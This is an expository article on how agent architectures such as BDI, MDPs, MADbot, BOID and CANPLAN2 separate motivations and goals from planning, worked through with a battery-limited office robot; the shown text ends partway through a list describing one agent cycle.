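# How agent architectures separate goals and motivations from reasoning about plans and actions

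## What are goals, plans, motivations and the meta-level in an agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions without a person directing each one. An agent architecture defines the agent's parts and how they exchange information and produce action. Many architectures keep the agent's goals in one part and handle planning and acting in another. Some add a part for motivations. A motivation is a lasting disposition, such as keeping the battery charged, that gives the agent a reason to adopt goals but, unlike a goal, is never completed.

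The best-known designs of this kind are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent has separate stores for what it takes to be true, what it wants and what it has committed itself to. Despite their psychological names, these stores can be simple data structures. In *BDI Agents*, a founding description of the software, Rao and Georgeff (1995) allow the belief store to be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions.

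### From a theory of intention to a program

Few people dispute that an agent needs something like beliefs and desires, but intentions are harder to justify. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) rejected the view that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs. "We are planning creatures," he wrote. People settle matters in advance, sometimes between options they like equally well, and the settled plan then guides them in ways that a desire does not. Intentions also have to be consistent in a way that desires don't. Someone who knows there is time for only one can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but it would be irrational to intend to do both.

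Philosophers still argue about what an intention is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), some followers of Elizabeth Anscombe hold that to intend an action is already to be under way with it, so no separate mental state is needed. A software designer can leave that question open, and whether a separate store of commitments is useful matters more to the design.

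Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argued that an agent needs plans because reasoning takes time and the world changes in the meantime. An agent that worked out the best action afresh at every moment would often choose one for a situation that had already passed. An adopted plan reduces the reasoning required by giving the agent a definite problem to solve, such as how to get to a meeting, and by ruling out options that clash with it. In their design, a compatibility filter checks each new option against the agent's existing plans. The agent then weighs the compatible options against each other. Options that clash are normally discarded, unless they meet the conditions, encoded in an override mechanism, under which the agent should reconsider a plan.

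If that mechanism is too sensitive, the agent reconsiders constantly and its plans save it no deliberation, but if it is not sensitive enough, the agent continues with a plan that events have already made unworkable. Deciding whether to keep a current intention or deliberate again is called intention reconsideration.

Rao and Georgeff met the same difficulty in air traffic control. Decision theory would have a system recalculate whenever anything changes, while an ordinary computer program runs to the end regardless. Their OASIS system, then on trial at Sydney airport, was a compromise between the two. Its sequencing agent kept to a landing schedule until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not make its assigned time. If the wind shifted but every aircraft could still arrive on time, the agent did not reconsider the schedule.

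The general interpreter that Rao and Georgeff first describe could not run as written because it relies on logical proofs that no program can be sure of computing. The practical version gives up some expressive power. It limits beliefs to plain facts about the present, uses a library of ready-made plans instead of planning from scratch, and represents each intention as a stack of plans adopted from that library. Here, "intention" means an adopted plan, although Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, point out that other writers use the word for the state the agent has committed itself to bringing about.

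### An office robot as a BDI agent

One example is a robot that works in four office rooms in a row, A, B, C and D, with its charger in A. Its battery holds up to 100 units, and each move to a neighbouring room uses 5. Its other actions use none, and one charging action in A fills the battery. The robot delivers parcels one at a time, stays charged and keeps the rooms tidy.

The robot's belief store holds its current room, its battery level, the location of any parcel and the condition of each room. Its goals can take several forms. "The parcel is in D" is a declarative goal, which describes a state of the world without specifying how to reach it. "Deliver the parcel" can instead be an event goal, a task that arrives as an event and that the robot handles by running a plan. According to *BDI Agent Architectures*, by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, an agent drops a declarative goal once it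 believes the state holds, but a change in beliefs generally doesn't remove a goal to do something. If a clerk carries the parcel to D, a robot with only the event goal may therefore still set off to fetch it. "Keep the battery above 20" is a maintenance goal, a condition to keep true over time.

Suppose the robot is in B with 60 units when it receives a message that there is a parcel in C addressed to D. One BDI cycle then goes as follows.

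1. The robot takes in events. The message joins the event queue, and the robot adds the parcel to its beliefs.
2. It looks for matching plans. Two plans in the library answer the arrival of a parcel. One delivers at once, on condition that the battery covers both the delivery and the journey back to A, which here comes to 25 units (two moves to reach D, three more to get home). The other charges first and applies when the battery falls short. With 60 units, the robot can use only the plan that delivers at once.
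3. It commits to that plan, which becomes a new intention: get to C, pick up the parcel, get to D, put it down.
4. It executes one step. "Get to C" is a subgoal, so executing it merely posts another event.

On the next turn the robot finds a plan for moving between rooms, stacks it on top of the delivery plan and carries out the new plan's first action. It rolls into C with 55 units left. Because the robot executes one step per turn, it checks for new events between steps, so an urgent event never has to wait for a whole delivery to finish. Rao and Georgeff's loop also removes whatever the agent has achieved or can no longer achieve on every turn.

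### Why, which and how

The designer of this robot must settle three separate questions: why a goal is worth having, which goal to pursue now, and how to pursue it. The differences between them become clear when resources are short. For example, suppose the robot is in C with a parcel for D and 20 units in its battery. Its maintenance goal has just failed, so it has a reason to charge as well as a reason to deliver.

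The library holds a plan for delivering and a plan for charging, so deciding which to do is harder than working out how to do either. If the robot delivers before charging, it reaches D with 15 units, exactly enough for the three moves home, and arrives at the charger with nothing left. If it charges before delivering, the parcel arrives five steps later. A crude interpreter may not make this choice. Some BDI languages, as de Silva and colleagues describe, execute one step of each intention in turn. This robot would then move to D for the parcel, move back to C for the charger, and try to put the parcel down in the wrong room with 10 units left.

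A sensible choice depends on how much a prompt delivery is worth compared with the risk of stranding the robot in a corridor. That information belongs to the reasons for the goals, not to the goals "the parcel is in D" and "the battery is above 20" themselves. BDI designs are often vague about this distinction. Rao and Georgeff's desires cover both objectives and the priorities or payoffs attached to them. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), a recent survey, likewise groups goals, preferences and values under desires. De Silva and colleagues report that most BDI languages offer no support for deliberating about whether to adopt a goal. In practice, the reason for a goal is often known only to the programmer. An architecture with explicit motivations represents that reason in the agent, typically with a number for how pressing each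 motivation is at the moment.

One reason to keep an agent's goals, plans and motivations in separate stores is that people can then inspect them. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) separates the part that makes decisions from the part that runs the motors, and checks by exhaustive search that an agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. The check doesn't need a model of the whole outside world. It covers only the agent's choices and not their effects, so an agent with a false belief can pass and still cause an accident.

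Keeping plans separate from the program that runs them also has a practical benefit. Rao and Georgeff report that when plans replaced FORTRAN rules in an air-combat simulation, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. This figure comes from the developers, and it supports writing plans in a readable form, but it is little evidence of whether motivations need a store of their own.

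### Object level, meta-level and two senses of "above"

Designers often draw motivations above goals, and they also draw a meta-level above ordinary reasoning. These are different relations.

Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, distinguish a ground level where the agent acts, an object level where it reasons about what to do, and a meta-level where it monitors and controls that reasoning. Their basic example is a planner that always has some plan ready and can improve it if given more time. The meta-level decides whether the expected improvement is worth the delay. If it is, the agent keeps planning; otherwise it executes the plan it has. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) make the same distinction in human psychology, between object-level processes such as remembering and deciding, and meta-level processes that assess how those are going and allocate mental resources to them.

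BDI languages can also have a meta-level. In JACK, one such language, when several plans fit a goal, the system posts a special goal to choose among them. A meta-level plan then makes the choice, perhaps based on how often each plan has succeeded. The meta-level plan controls the agent's reasoning but doesn't give the agent a reason to want the original goal.

A motivation is above a goal in the sense that it explains why the agent has the goal. It need not control the agent's reasoning. The office robot's disposition to stay charged can produce the goal of reaching the charger without affecting how long the robot spends planning the route. A rule that stops all planning after two seconds does control reasoning, so it belongs to the meta-level, but it involves no motivation. An architecture can therefore have motivations without meta-level control, or the reverse. A designer can also choose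 to have one motivation both produce goals and control planning, so that a low battery produces the charging goal and makes the robot stop refining its tidying schedule.

### The same robot as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models choice with no store for goals or intentions. Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, define it as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩, where

- S is a finite set of states,
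- A is a finite set of actions (no relation to room A),
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s,
- R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. How the robot reached C does not affect what happens next unless the designer includes that history in the state.

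A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted return, the expected value of the reward sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 instead of growing without limit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that in standard MDPs, a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal from every state.

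Value iteration, which Richard Bellman published in 1957, finds such a policy. It starts with a guess at the value of each state, usually zero, and repeatedly applies

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Vₙ(s′) ].

The new value of a state is the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. In a simplified version of the office problem, a robot carries one parcel for D and gets a reward of 10 for putting it down there, with γ = 0.9 and no battery limit. After the first sweep through the states, D has a value of 10 and the other rooms have a value of 0. The second sweep gives C a value of 9, the third gives B 8.1, and the fourth gives A 7.29. The policy that follows from these values is to move right until D, then put the parcel down.

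In a partially observable MDP, the agent does not see the state directly. It receives only observations whose probabilities depend on the state, as when a robot reads its battery level from an unreliable gauge. The agent therefore keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, and its policy maps each distribution to an action.

The full office robot needs a bigger state, made up of its room (4 possibilities), its battery level in steps of 5 (21), which of the four rooms are tidy (16 combinations) and the status of the parcel (17). The parcel's status has 17 possibilities because there may be no parcel (1), one waiting in any room for delivery to any of the other three (12), or one on board for any of the four (4). This gives 4 × 21 × 16 × 17 = 22,848 states. The robot has seven actions: move left, move right, pick up, put down, tidy, charge and wait. T includes the chance that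 a new parcel appears or that a tidy room becomes untidy. For R, a designer might choose 10 for putting a parcel down at its address, −1 per step for each untidy room, and −100 for a move that empties the battery anywhere but in A.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) says that the computation for one sweep of value iteration is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is about 3.7 billion even in this toy example. Most transitions are impossible, and a sensible program skips them, but each additional room that can be tidy or untidy still doubles the number of combinations of tidy and untidy rooms.

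Once the sweeps have converged, the robot in C with a parcel for D and 20 units left doesn't need to deliberate, because the policy already contains an action for that state. The need to stay charged is represented only by the penalty of 100, which is weighed against the 10 for a delivery and the 1 for an untidy room. The policy has no rule about staying above 20 units.

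## How are motivations represented, and how do they produce goals?

A designer who wants the office robot to represent the reasons for its goals as well as the goals must solve several problems. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* divides these into encoding the system's drives, generating particular goals from those drives in the current situation, and selecting which goals to act on.

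### Drives and motives

Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, used "motivation" for whatever controls attention at a given time. Simon was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had pointed out that almost all human activity serves several motives at once, while the activity of existing programs did not. Simon started from the fact that people can attend to only a few things at a time. A creature with several needs therefore has to take them in some order, and a simple arrangement is a queue. If hunger evokes the goal of finding food while the creature is busy, that goal waits until the current task ends.

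A queue works only if the needs take up a small part of the creature's time and each goal arises early enough. Hunger has to begin well before starvation, and how early depends on how much food the body stores and how long the search may take. Suppose the office robot's charging goal arises when the battery drops below 40 units, and its delivery plan no longer checks the battery. The robot is in D with 40 units and has to deliver a parcel from A to D. Moving to C leaves it with 35 units, so the charging goal arises and joins the queue behind the delivery. The robot reaches A with 25 units, picks up the parcel next to the charger and leaves without charging. It arrives in D with 10 units, but needs 15 to get back to the charger.

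Simon added an interrupt for needs that cannot wait. Each drive's level rises with the hours of deprivation, and when it reaches a threshold, the drive's goal becomes urgent and interrupts the running program. With this interrupt, the robot would set the delivery aside in C, charge in A and then resume the delivery.

Simon also allowed for purposes that never become separate goals. In his example, a hungry gentleman meets several criteria at once by dressing for dinner and eating legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork. Simon saw no need to call any one of these criteria the goal, at least for deciding when to stop. On this view, a designer could make tidiness a condition on how the robot delivers parcels rather than a separate drive.

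The philosopher Aaron Sloman extended Simon's ideas. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, argued that understanding emotions requires first understanding motives, because emotions involve one motive disturbing processes that other motives started. They counted any representation used in deciding what to do as a motive, including tastes, preferences and ideals. Some motives specify goals directly. Others, called motive generators, create new motives, and motive comparators settle conflicts between motives. In the office robot, a generator might produce a motive to charge whenever the battery runs low, and a comparator might rank charging above tidying.

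Sloman and Croucher also noticed that a subgoal can become a motive. An agent that loses the record of why it adopted a subgoal may come to value it as an end. For example, an office robot that lost the record that it goes to room A to charge would keep going there after someone had moved the charger.

### Luck and d'Inverno's framework

Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, turned this two-level picture into a formal specification. Their standard example is greed. Greed does not describe a state of affairs to bring about, but it may, if the agent's other motivations permit, give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. (By their own definition a goal is a state of affairs in the environment, so "having the bank's money" would fit better than "robbing a bank".)

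One way to represent a motivation is as a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is the kind of motivation, v is a real number giving its strength, and b is true if the strength is fixed and false if it varies. Hunger, for example, grows while an agent goes without food and shrinks when it eats. An agent can act on a motivation whose strength exceeds a threshold, or it can act on whichever motivation is strongest.

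The triple records a strength but gives no formula for it. In an earlier version of the work, Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, acknowledged that they had not specified how motivations change in response to the environment. A designer has to supply that part. For the office robot, let the strength of the energy motivation be 100 minus the battery level, and let the delivery motivation have a fixed strength of 50 while a parcel is waiting. With 45 units in the battery, the robot then holds ⟨energy, 55, false⟩ and ⟨delivery, 50, true⟩. The two rules give these results:

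| Battery | Energy strength | Delivery strength | Goal with a threshold of 60 | Goal if the strongest wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | none | parcel delivered |
| 45 | 55 | 50 | none | robot charged |
| 35 | 65 | 50 | robot charged | robot charged |

At 45 units, the threshold rule leaves the robot with nothing to do, although a parcel is waiting and the battery is less than half full. A delivery strength fixed at 50 can never cross a threshold of 60, so this robot would never deliver anything unless someone gave it the goal. A separate threshold for each motivation would fix that.

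The strongest-wins rule always selects a motivation, but the selection can change at a bad moment. If the robot leaves B for D with a parcel and 55 units of battery, delivery is in control. When it arrives in D, the battery is at 45 and energy takes over, even though the robot only has to put the parcel down to finish. Bratman's argument for commitment applies here, because something has to keep the robot on its delivery for one more step.

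Under the threshold rule, a motivation does little more than a maintenance goal could. For example, "keep the battery above 20" and "charge when the energy strength reaches 80" trigger charging at the same battery level. The strength becomes useful when the agent compares it with the strength of another motivation.

Luck and d'Inverno also use motivations to define autonomy. Their hierarchy has four levels, each of which adds a condition to the one before it:

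- An entity has attributes (attributes ≠ ∅).
- An object is an entity that can do something (capableof ≠ ∅).
- An agent is an object with goals (goals ≠ ∅).
- An autonomous agent is an agent with motivations (motivations ≠ ∅).

By this definition, even a cup can be an agent. A cup on a desk is an object, but it becomes an agent when someone fills it with tea, because it then serves that person's goal of storing tea. This doesn't imply that the cup has the goal in any inner sense. Luck and d'Inverno defend the choice by arguing that, for their purposes, cups and robots differ only in what they can do for someone. A robot on a car production line can generate its own goals. It has motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally fits tyres, but it adopts the goal of recharging when its power runs low and of pausing when it is close to overheating.

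Read literally, the specification's definitions allow such a robot to generate new goals only while it already has one. Once it has finished every task and has no goals, it still has motivations but no longer counts as an agent, because an agent must have a goal. It is therefore not an autonomous agent either, and the operation for generating goals applies only to autonomous agents. Dropping the requirement that an autonomous agent already have a goal would fix this.

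### Choosing a set of goals

The framework describes goal generation in Z, a notation for specifying software with sets and logic. A Z specification consists of schemas, each listing variables and the conditions they must meet. A prime marks a variable's value after an operation, so goals′ is the agent's set of goals afterwards.

The schema AssessGoals gives the agent a store of known goals, the goalbase, which must not be empty and must contain all the agent's current goals. It also introduces a function that scores sets of goals:

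motiveeffectgenerate : ℙMotivation → ℙGoal → ℙGoal → ℤ

ℙ stands for "a set of". The function takes the agent's motivations, its current goals and a candidate set of new goals, and returns a whole number measuring how much the new goals would serve the motivations. A shorter function, satisfygenerate, gives the same score with the agent's actual motivations and goals filled in. A matching pair of functions, with "destroy" in place of "generate", scores the effect of giving up goals.

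GenerateGoals then adds the best-scoring set:

∃ gs ⊆ goalbase • (∀ os ⊆ goalbase • satisfygenerate gs ≥ satisfygenerate os) ∧ goals′ = goals ∪ gs

The agent adds to its goals a set gs of known goals that scores at least as high as every other set os. DestroyGoals has the same form but uses satisfydestroy as the score and sets goals′ = goals \ gs, so the agent gives up the goals whose removal benefits it most.

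An autonomous agent applies the same scoring to requests from others, adopting someone else's goal only if no other set of known goals would score higher. Bill may therefore refuse when Anne asks him to help her move a table, but a non-autonomous object such as a cup cannot refuse to hold tea.

Suppose the office robot has 35 units left and a goalbase of two goals, "charged" and "parcel delivered", so it has four sets to score. If the scores are the motivation strengths and add up, the empty set gets 0, "parcel delivered" gets 50, "charged" gets 65 and the pair gets 115, so the robot adopts both goals. It would also adopt both at 45 units, where the threshold rule produced no goal and the strongest-wins rule produced one. With additive scores, GenerateGoals adopts every known goal that has a positive score.

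For the schema to be selective, the scoring function has to give lower scores to goals that conflict with each other. Luck and d'Inverno do want the agent to avoid goals incompatible with those it already has. But whether two goals are incompatible often depends on how the agent would carry them out. If the clerk in D needs the parcel within two steps, a trip to the charger would make the delivery late, and detecting that conflict requires knowing the route. The scoring function therefore needs some of the knowledge that the architecture was supposed to keep in the planning part.

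It also makes the search slow. A goalbase of n goals has 2ⁿ subsets, so 20 goals give 1,048,576 sets to compare. A computer that scores a million sets a second would take about a second for 20 goals, but almost 13 days for 40. If the scores were additive, the agent could judge each goal separately, and 20 evaluations would be enough for 20 goals. The interactions that make the schema selective prevent this, so running the specification literally means comparing every set. But a Z schema describes the result an operation must have without prescribing a method, so a program could consider only the few goals relevant to whichever motivation has just become pressing, at the risk of missing the best set.

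A more serious gap is that Luck and d'Inverno specify only the type of the scoring function. For any set of goals an agent might adopt, some function ranks that set best, such as one that scores it 1 and every other set 0. The schema therefore rules out no choice of goals from the goalbase until a designer defines the function. Luck and d'Inverno reply that they want "simple yet adequate models" and a framework that accommodates many mechanisms, including Norman and Long's alarms, which limit the goals that reach an agent's attention. That is reasonable for a common vocabulary, but a designer cannot use the framework alone to predict which goals the robot will have at 45 units.

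The schemas also omit part of the accompanying text's rule that an agent should select new goals unless it would gain more by destroying old ones. GenerateGoals and DestroyGoals each find their own best set, but neither compares its score with the other's.

### Can one number rank every motive?

The scoring function returns a single whole number, so it can rank any two sets of goals. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, had already argued against this kind of measure. One goal may serve a person's disposition to stay healthy, while another serves the disposition to keep up good social relations. They held that even if each disposition had its own scale, there would be no way to convert values from one scale to the other. A common scale would also make preferences transitive, meaning that someone who prefers x to y and y to z would prefer x to z, but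 they took it as a fact that people's preferences are not transitive.

They added that some considerations affect decisions without having a numerical strength. A committee member who refuses to tolerate discrimination opposes a proposal on recognising that it is discriminatory. Calling this motive infinitely strong would add a number that plays no part in the decision. Urgency is also hard to reduce to a single strength that rises over time. At a quarter to five, a traveller has exactly fifteen minutes to catch a train that leaves at five, while a late essay may lose five points a day, and the urgency of planting seeds comes and goes with the seasons.

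These objections are strongest when applied to people. The office robot has to do something at every step, so a designer who refuses to compare charging with delivery still needs a way to choose between them. But a sensible formula for the strength of the energy motivation may need to include the distance to the charger as well as the battery level, because fifteen units are enough in B and only just enough in D.

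Morignot and Hayes-Roth, in *Why does an Agent Act*, accepted a common scale and made it adjustable. They adapted five motivations from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs: physiological needs (the battery level), safety, affiliation (helping other agents), achievement and learning. Each has a strength, which depends on the agent's state, and a weight, which sets how much it counts relative to the others. They call the list of weights a motivational profile. The agent scores each reasoning step it could take next by the goal that the step serves:

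score = Σᵢ (weightᵢ × strengthᵢ × relevanceᵢ)

Relevance measures how much the goal bears on motivation i. Because the contributions add up, a goal that serves two motivations can outscore one that serves only the strongest motivation. Suppose the office robot has 45 units, weights of 1 for energy and delivery, and a parcel addressed to A, where the charger is. If delivering the parcel has a relevance of 1 to the delivery motivation and 0.5 to the energy motivation, it scores 50 + 27.5 = 77.5, while charging alone scores 55. If the designer doubles the weight on energy, charging scores 110 and delivering the parcel scores 105.

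Morignot and Hayes-Roth describe a "starving artist" profile, which weights learning above physical needs, and a "tank on a battlefield" profile, which weights achievement above safety. They tried the design on a mobile robot, or a simulation of it, in their laboratory's offices. When the physiological need passed a threshold during an errand to fetch a book and make copies, the robot generated a goal to recharge, went to the nearest outlet and then resumed the errand. The trial showed that the mechanism runs, but they had not yet defined a measure of performance, so it gives no evidence that one profile does better than another, or better than no profile.

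### MADbot

MADbot, short for "Motivated And Goal Directed Robot", connects motivations to a general-purpose planner. Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* illustrates it with a simulated Mars rover. Each motivation has a name, a value and an importance, and monitors a variable of the rover's state. Conserve-energy tracks the battery, acquire-data tracks the time since the last panoramic image, communicate-image-data tracks free storage, and relocalise tracks the distance travelled since the rover last fixed its position. When a value crosses its threshold, the motivation component generates a goal and passes it on. Importance is separate from value so that, for instance, recharging can take precedence over photographing an interesting rock.

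In Coddington's worked example, the rover starts with 100 units of charge and two goals from a science team, each to photograph an object. By the time it has taken the first photograph, 116 units of time have passed, more than the acquire-data threshold of 100, so the rover adopts the goal of taking a panorama and changes its plan. It takes the panorama and sets off for the second object. Two drives later, it is at waypoint 3 with 30 units of charge, below the threshold of 40, so it adopts the goal of recharging.

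The same figures show how crude a fixed threshold can be. One drive earlier, the rover was at waypoint 5, which has a recharge point, with exactly 40 units of charge. A recharge goal arises only below 40, so the rover drove on. It is now at waypoint 3, where it could have fixed its position, but its distance counter is at 58 and the threshold is 60. Driving the 10 units back to the charger will push the counter past 60, and the rover will then have to return to waypoint 3 to fix its position.

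Coddington reports a more dangerous fault, which is that the rover could run out of charge before it recharged, much like the office robot with its queue. The planner in this design has no model of the battery, so it can produce a plan that uses more charge than the rover has. Some time always passes between generating the recharging goal and achieving it, and the planner often lengthened this delay by putting the new goal at the end of the plan.

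Coddington therefore tried a version that builds four of the motivations into the planner's description of the actions. In this version, the rover may drive to a waypoint only if the drive would leave enough charge and keep the other quantities within bounds. Of the three planners tested, one reported that no plan existed and one stopped after 30 minutes without finding one. The third, SGPlan, found a plan that stayed within every limit but contained redundant actions. It too failed when Coddington removed the recharge point at waypoint 5 without enlarging the battery. The other two planners found plans quickly when only one or two motivations were built in. This version also cannot act unless someone gives it a goal.

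As a compromise, Coddington proposes building the critical motivations, energy and position, into the planner and leaving the others to generate goals as before. This in effect concedes that fully separating motivations from planning is unsafe for the battery. MADbot also has a component for choosing among competing goals, but how it should choose was left to future work.

### Rules in place of strengths

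Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, object to thresholds in general. Suppose a robot recharges only when its battery falls below 50 per cent. If it is idle beside a charger with its battery at 90 per cent, the rule gives it no reason to top up, even though charging would not interfere with other work. They propose writing motivations as default rules, which hold unless a stronger reason overrides them. One such rule makes more charge in the near future desirable whenever the battery is less than full, and its priority rises as the charge falls. An idle robot then recharges, while a busy one keeps working until the need to charge becomes pressing.

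Rules can also express desires that thresholds don't capture naturally, such as not wanting to be in Chicago if its airports are closed. They help explain why a goal arises when it does. A traveller who forgot to pack toothpaste may do nothing about it until they see a drugstore. Wassel and Thomason derive the wish for toothpaste from a standing desire to brush one's teeth, and the drugstore provides the opportunity to buy it.

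*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes an agent that generates its goals entirely from prioritised rules. The letters stand for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and each component contains if-then rules. The agent starts from what it observes and applies the rules in order of priority, skipping any rule whose conclusion contradicts what it has already accepted. Its goals come from the resulting set of conclusions. The order of the components determines the agent's character, so an agent that puts obligations before desires is "social" and one that does the reverse is "selfish".

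For the office robot, an obligation might be "if a parcel is waiting, deliver it next" and a desire "if the battery is below 50, charge next". A belief rule records that the robot cannot do both next. If a parcel is waiting and the battery has 45 units left, a social robot delivers and a selfish one charges. The designer does not have to give a delivery a numerical strength, and can see from the order of the rules why a goal won. But the social robot would also deliver first with 10 units left, unless the designer added a higher-priority rule for emergencies. A numerical strength handles such changes of degree without an extra rule, as does Wassel and Thomason's rising priority.

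Prioritised rules handle compromise poorly. Wassel and Thomason imagine a dieter who is equally drawn to a slice of cheesecake and to keeping to the diet. Default logic gives one acceptable outcome for each, and the agent has to pick between them. A low-calorie dessert might be the sensible choice, but neither outcome includes it because no rule leads to it. An agent using Morignot and Hayes-Roth's sum could easily choose the dessert, provided that someone had given it a relevance to both motives. Wassel and Thomason leave the problem of compromise open.

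### Where the motivations come from

All these designs take the basic motivations as given. Luck and d'Inverno say these can be regarded as innate. In their definitions, something becomes an agent by taking on a goal from another agent, which must have got the goal from somewhere. To avoid an infinite regress, they define autonomous agents, whose goals come from their own motivations. This ends the chain of borrowed goals but doesn't explain why an agent has greed or hunger.

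Animals' motivations plausibly come from evolution, but a robot's come from its designer, which is in tension with the idea of autonomy from which Luck and d'Inverno begin. They cite the roboticist Luc Steels, who considers most robots automatic but not autonomous, because they are not independent of their designers' control. The office robot can adopt the goal of charging without being asked, but its designer chose the energy motivation, its formula and the threshold. By Steels's standard, a robot that generates its own goals is still not autonomous if its designer controls the motivations that produce them.

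Other designs let the agent change more of itself. Morignot and Hayes-Roth's robot can change the weights on its needs, for example by giving physical needs more weight in a building with few electrical outlets. It cannot control the functions that turn its state into needs, and a designer still has to decide how it should adjust the weights. Sloman's motive generators can add new motives while an agent runs, so fewer motives have to be there from the start, though the first generators still have to come from outside the agent.

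## How does an agent combine reacting to events with adopting goals of its own?

An agent whose motivations produce goals must also respond to events, such as a message arriving, a corridor being blocked or a clerk moving a parcel. BDI languages began with mechanisms for responding to events, and their designers later added ways for an agent to adopt goals that nobody had asked it to pursue.

### Plans that answer events

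AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996, is one of the most frequently cited BDI languages. Its plans are rules of the form

e : ψ ← P

where e is an event, ψ is a context condition that the agent must believe, and P is the plan body, a sequence of actions and subgoals. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, give this rule for a mobile robot:

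+!l(X,Y) : bc(B) & B > 0.2 ← go(X,Y)

The event, marked by "+!", is the arrival of a goal to be at location (X,Y). If the robot believes its battery charge B is above 20 per cent, it performs the action "go". An event can also be a change in the agent's beliefs, such as noticing a piece of waste. An event from outside starts a new intention, which here means an adopted plan.

The goal l(X,Y) is an event goal because the interpreter uses it only to find a matching plan, although it looks like a description of where the robot should be. Once "go" has finished, the goal counts as handled, even if somebody has pushed the robot away in the meantime.

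A designer can still write plans that bring about the right states, but van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) point out in *Goals in Agent Systems* that the goals then only specify how the agent should behave. The agent can't consult them when a plan fails for a reason nobody foresaw, and it can't tell when to give up. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, could not see how to define sensible commitment for event goals, because in principle nobody knows why the agent is executing them.

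A programmer can add the missing record without changing AgentSpeak. Hübner and colleagues put a test, ?l(X,Y), at the end of the plan, so that the plan fails unless the robot believes it has arrived. They also add a rule that succeeds at once if the robot is already there, and another that stops the plan as soon as the robot believes it has arrived. A preprocessor writes these extra rules. So an agent can behave as if it had declarative goals while its program contains only event rules. But the agent has no single place where another of its parts, or a person, can look up the goal.

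### Goals that carry their own ending conditions

Sardina and Padgham's language CANPLAN2, published in 2007, makes the record part of the language. Its central construct is

Goal(φs, !e, φf)

where φs is the success condition, !e is an event that calls up plans, and φf is the failure condition. For the office robot, a delivery could be Goal(parcel in D, !deliver, parcel withdrawn). The robot takes on this goal only if it believes neither condition already holds and it has a plan for the event. It stops with success when it believes the parcel is in D, whoever put it there, and stops with failure when it believes the sender has withdrawn the parcel. If a plan runs to the end and the parcel still isn't in D, the robot goes back to its full set of delivery plans and tries again.

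That persistence can go too far when the goal is only a means to something else. Sardina and Padgham imagine a thirsty agent that adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda, but the shop has only bottled water left. An AgentSpeak agent may drop the whole intention, including the goal of quenching its thirst, because its next step is blocked. An agent written in CAN or CANPLAN, the predecessors of CANPLAN2, may wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. A CANPLAN2 agent gives up on soda and buys water.

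The agent checks for alternatives from the bottom up. It first looks for another way to buy soda. If there is none, the soda goal is blocked, and the agent looks for another plan for the goal above it. It abandons the blocked plan only if it can start the alternative. If the shop had no water either, the agent would keep the soda goal and wait. That is reasonable if a delivery is due, but the failure condition has to cover cases where waiting is useless, such as when the shop is closing down. Sardina and Padgham also concede that an agent could retry forever if its plans can always run but never achieve the goal.

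They prove that CANPLAN2 agents are single-minded. An agent with beliefs B is single-minded if, for every declarative goal it is actively pursuing,

B ⊭ φs and B ⊭ φf

meaning that its beliefs imply neither the success condition nor the failure condition. The theorem states that an agent that starts out single-minded remains so after every cycle, whatever its environment does. CAN and CANPLAN lack this property, so their agents could go on pursuing something they had already achieved.

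The guarantee concerns beliefs, so a robot that wrongly believes the parcel is in D will stop delivering it. Likewise, "impossible" means only that the agent believes the programmer's failure condition is true. If the only failure condition is "parcel withdrawn", a robot sent to collect a parcel that has burned will keep trying.

### A library of reasons to adopt goals

So far every goal has come from an event or from another plan. CANPLAN2 adds a motivation library, a set of rules of the form

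ψ ⇝ Goal(φs, !e, φf)

in which believing ψ is a reason to adopt the goal. Sardina and Padgham's example is a cleaning robot that Rao had used earlier:

RoomDirty ∧ ¬Busy ⇝ Goal(¬RoomDirty, !clean, HasWork)

A rule lets the robot adopt the goal of a clean room when it believes that the room is dirty and that it isn't busy. The goal succeeds when the room is no longer dirty, and the robot drops it if it has work to do. The rule stays in the library after the room is clean, so it resembles a motivation, although it has no strength.

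The agent adds the goal as a new intention when the rule is in the library, the agent believes ψ, and it isn't already pursuing the same goal as a top-level intention. The last condition stops the robot from adopting another cleaning goal on every cycle while the floor is dirty.

Each cycle has a fixed order:

1. The agent executes one step of one intention, or removes an intention that has finished or is stuck with no declarative goal.
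2. It takes in all pending events. Requests become new intentions, and sensor readings change its beliefs.
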